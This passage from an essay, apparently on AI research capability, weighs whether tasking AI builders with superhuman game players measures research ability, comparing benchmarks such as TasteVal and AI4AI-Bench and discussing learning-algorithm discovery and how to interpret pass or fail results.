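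In TasteVal, the system under test describes each experiment in words instead of writing code for it. A second agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret but published an unused one as an example. In this example, the system gets about five billion tokens (short pieces of text) from web pages in nine languages. It must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model that predicts new text as well as possible. Each attempt can use 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU.

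Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts do the tasks, at least two on each, and used the best attempt as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score / compute the model needed to reach it.

A model's multiplier is 2 if it takes 20 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of compute, has doubled only about every 15 months. A test that recorded only the finished game player's strength could miss most of this progress.

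TasteVal also found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The best human experts began by measuring how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. In the game trials, builders of chess engines and StarCraft II bots made much the same mistake as Claude when they trusted the results of a few games. The shared weakness is a modest sign that the two kinds of test draw on the same skills.

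Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, test whether agents can improve a training algorithm. An agent receives a working research codebase and has four hours on one GPU to change it. The ten codebases cover different kinds of training, such as fine-tuning a language model on examples or teaching one to act through trial and error. Chi and colleagues then run the changed code from scratch for up to 12 hours and grade the resulting model with an evaluation that the agent could not run. An agent that improves on the original algorithm gets

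score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement over the original / largest possible improvement).

One task is to remove weights from a language model while keeping it as accurate as possible. The measure is perplexity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and rises as predictions get worse. The original algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4. If an agent lowers it to 16.2, the improvement on the logarithmic scale that Chi and colleagues use is 1.19 out of a possible 3.98, or 30%, so the score is 0.37.

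Across six systems at various effort settings, the average score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent failed to match the original algorithm. More than half of the submissions that made a recognisable change altered only how the training ran, such as its length or learning rate. These averaged 0.126, while submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226. Stronger systems changed how the model learns more often, so those changes may not have caused the higher scores.

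These scores look worse than they are because a score of 1 means perfection, which no algorithm could reach on tasks such as predicting text. Chi and colleagues had no human experts try the tasks, so the results show how often agents beat an existing algorithm, but not how they compare with a researcher. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Some of the agents' work was still impressive. On a task about averaging the weights of 72 models, one agent began by writing a tool that cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. Straka made the same kind of decision in rewriting the Generals.io simulator.

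| | Superhuman game player | AI4AI-Bench | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Build a complete player | Improve an existing training algorithm | Choose and interpret experiments |
| Computing budget | Thousands of GPU-hours | 4 GPU-hours, then a run of up to 12 | 40 GPU-hours |
| Standard of comparison | The best human players | The original algorithm and a perfect score | The best expert attempt |
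| Who writes the code | The builder | The agent under test | A separate agent |
| Link to language-model research | Indirect | Direct in most tasks | Direct |

The game task's advantage over both benchmarks is that it gives a system weeks to build up its own tools, pursue a wrong approach and recover. But both benchmarks are much closer to the work that AI laboratories do, and a system can attempt them for a few hundred dollars.

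### What the task leaves out

Human researchers have to decide which problems are worth working on, but this task does not test that skill because the examiner sets the goal. The builder chooses its own smaller problems, and in Generals.io that choice decided the outcome. However, the builder never has to ask whether a stronger player would be useful or possible. TasteVal does not test this skill either, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, so combining the two tests would still leave it untested.

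Games also give unusually clear feedback. A practice game ends in a win or a loss within minutes, while a language-model researcher may have no good way to measure how helpful an answer is. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of clear feedback by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. If the effect is real, tests with clear scoring make AI systems look about twice as efficient as they would be on vaguer problems.

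However, the builder knows only who won each practice game and has no direct way to find out how the player would do against the best humans. Brown faced this problem with Libratus, as did the agents that built the chess engines Acher and Jézéquel measured. Working out how to measure progress is therefore part of the task, as it is in much AI research.

A more serious objection is that a builder may be able to succeed by adapting published code, such as that for Ataraxos or the Generals.io player, without contributing a new idea. Yet most human research also consists of combining and adjusting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify the experts' final submissions. It classified 20% as tuning an existing recipe, 72% as combining existing parts, 8% as changing one of the parts, and none as inventing a new part. Demanding more originality from a builder than the experts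 showed would be unreasonable. The examiner can instead run the best published recipe on the same budget and grade the builder on how much it improves on that result, much as Chi and colleagues do with their original algorithms.

Straka's success also shows how much easier the task has become. A master's student with two co-authors did in about nine months what once seemed to require a large company. Passing today would therefore not show that a builder can replace a leading research team. It could still be important, because research might speed up considerably if a company could run thousands of copies of a system that reliably did the work of a strong master's student. This is the feedback loop that Forethought describes.

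Other gaps come from the difference between games and language models:

- **Data.** In self-play, the player produces its own training data. Language-model teams have to find, filter and judge enormous amounts of text. Imitation learning involves some of this work, as it did for the first Generals.io player, but a builder can often avoid it.
- **Runs that cannot be repeated.** A laboratory may get only one chance at its largest training run. The examiner can imitate this with a budget that allows only one full-length run. OpenAI Five's team was in this position for ten months.
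- **Coordination.** Hundreds of people may work on one language model, while Gauntlet's builders work alone. An examiner could give the task to a team of agents, but the game is small enough for one builder, so a team would have little need to cooperate.

The lack of data work is probably the most serious of these. The examiner could require the player to learn from human games, but judging by AlphaGo Zero, Ataraxos and the second Generals.io player, a good builder should often do without human games.

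### Can AI systems invent learning methods?

A builder can pass the test without inventing anything, so the best evidence about invention comes from other work. Programs have been discovering learning rules for several years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that discovered a rule for learning from rewards, replacing the usual human-written one. The program also found its own substitute for the value estimate that most such methods use. Although it had practised only in toy environments, its rule also worked on Atari video games.

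In 2025 Oh and other researchers published a more powerful system, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. It works in a loop:

1. Many agents learn to play games. A separate neural network, the meta-network, tells each agent what to learn from its experience, so the meta-network acts as the learning rule.
2. The system measures how well the agents play after learning.
3. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have helped the agents learn better, and makes that change.
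4. The agents continue with the improved rule, and new agents replace old ones.

The resulting rule beat several human-designed rules, including on games not used to discover it. This is evidence that a machine can improve the methods of machine learning. But people decided what kinds of rule the meta-network could represent, and the system found a good one through a long series of small adjustments, which did not require diagnosing failures in existing methods.

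A builder could now afford a small search of this kind. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes one that took about 616 GPU-hours, close to the total for the final Generals.io run, though on less powerful GPUs. Mainly because of cost, its agents ran for at most a million steps, compared with up to 200 million in DiscoRL. It is not certain that a million steps is enough.

Language models can search for new methods by rewriting code. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* reports a new version of CFR, the poker method, that was the least exploitable of those tested on 15 of 18 small games. The search had used four of the games to judge its candidates, and the researchers later removed by hand the parts of the method that turned out to help mainly on those four. The simpler version was typically about 24% less exploitable than the original on games outside the search, but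 about six times as exploitable on the four search games. One of the most important remaining features was ignoring the first 500 rounds when averaging strategies. Each test lasted 1,000 rounds, so this cutoff may suit longer runs less well.

People still made some of the most important decisions in these projects, including what the search could change and how to score the results. TasteVal gave systems more freedom, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented method among 540 final submissions from 18 models, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did not invent a method either, so 40 GPU-hours may be too little compute to invent one, or the tasks may not have required it. A game on which every published method fails, with a budget of thousands of GPU-hours, would be a better test of whether systems can invent methods.

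### What a pass or a failure would mean

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The builder passes with a published recipe | It can finish a long engineering project, which reveals little about research |
| It passes, and clearly beats the best recipe on equal compute | It can find out why a method falls short and improve it |
| It passes with a new method that also works on other games | It can invent useful methods |
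| It fails where human experts succeed on the same budget | It lacks a skill that the task needs, and its records may show which |
| It fails where human experts also fail | Very little |

How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how easily a builder without research ability could achieve one. Suppose an examiner starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a system can do independent research. A system that can do research would pass 60% of the time, and a good engineer without that ability would pass 30% of the time by following a recipe. After a pass, the chance that the system can do research is

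0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46.

Now suppose the examiner finds a game for which no recipe works. A capable researcher passes only 40% of the time, but the engineer's chance drops to 5%. A pass then raises the probability that the system is a capable researcher to 77%. A failure lowers it to about 20% in the first case and 21% in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a pass is far more informative when the game has no recipe, while a failure remains ambiguous.

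A builder's failure would not necessarily show that it is weak at AI research, because human researchers have also fallen short. DeepMind's teams did original research on StarCraft II and Stratego, but neither AlphaStar nor DeepNash became superhuman. To tell whether the builder was weak or the task was too hard, an examiner would need human experts to attempt the same game with the same compute. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for their experts, 500 hours of one person's work would cost about $60,000.

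A failure would also be a poor reason to relax safety precautions. A system that cannot manage a long project to build a game player might still speed up a laboratory's research by running hundreds of smaller experiments with clear measures of success, as TasteVal suggests.

### Would the scores predict research ability?

The obvious check is to give many AI systems both the game and a separate research test and see whether the same systems do well on both. Very little data of this kind exists. Three models appear in both Gauntlet's roguelike trials and AI4AI-Bench. In the roguelike, Claude Opus 5 was close to a perfect score even partway through its sessions, GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 86%, and Claude Sonnet 5's unfinished players won between 1 and 37 of 80 games. On AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues rank the three in the same order, with scores of 0.250, 0.191 and 0.145. The two orders would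 match by chance one time in six, so the match is encouraging but weak evidence.

Even a strong correlation could be misleading, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. The useful question is whether the game score predicts research ability any better than a general measure of capability does. If *g* is the game score, *r* the research score and *c* general capability, the correlation between game and research scores after allowing for capability is

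(ρ(g,r) − ρ(g,c) × ρ(r,c)) / √((1 − ρ(g,c)²) × (1 − ρ(r,c)²)),

where ρ is the ordinary correlation between two measures. Suppose the game and research scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, and 0.81 with each other. The result is zero, so the game adds nothing. If their correlation with each other is 0.90 instead, the result is 0.47, and the game is measuring something extra that matters for research. This is a practical concern, because Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier closely follows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An examiner could get that score without running a game at all.

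Such a study would need many systems. An observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95 with ten systems, and 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. Running three sessions for each of 20 systems, at the 5,000 GPU-hours per session suggested earlier, would cost about $780,000 in computing alone. A smaller game might make the study affordable, but it would also shorten the task, and its length is what distinguishes it from the existing benchmarks.

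The study should include several games. If a builder's results on one game do not predict its results on another, they are unlikely to predict its results on language models. In CodeClash, the ranking of models changed from game to game, which is some reason to doubt that results will carry over. The study could also test people on the task. If those with strong research records did better than equally good programmers without such records, that would be some evidence that the task measures research skill.

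The most convincing evidence would come from testing whether game scores predict later research results. Examiners could publish each system's game score, then record what the system achieves in a real laboratory over the following months, such as how many of its proposed changes to language-model training still work in a full-scale test. They would have to repeat the check as new models came out, because once developers train models on tasks like these, scores could rise much faster than the ability to do research. Chi and colleagues designed their scores to be useful for training agents as well as testing them, and Jang is looking for buyers for game-building environments.
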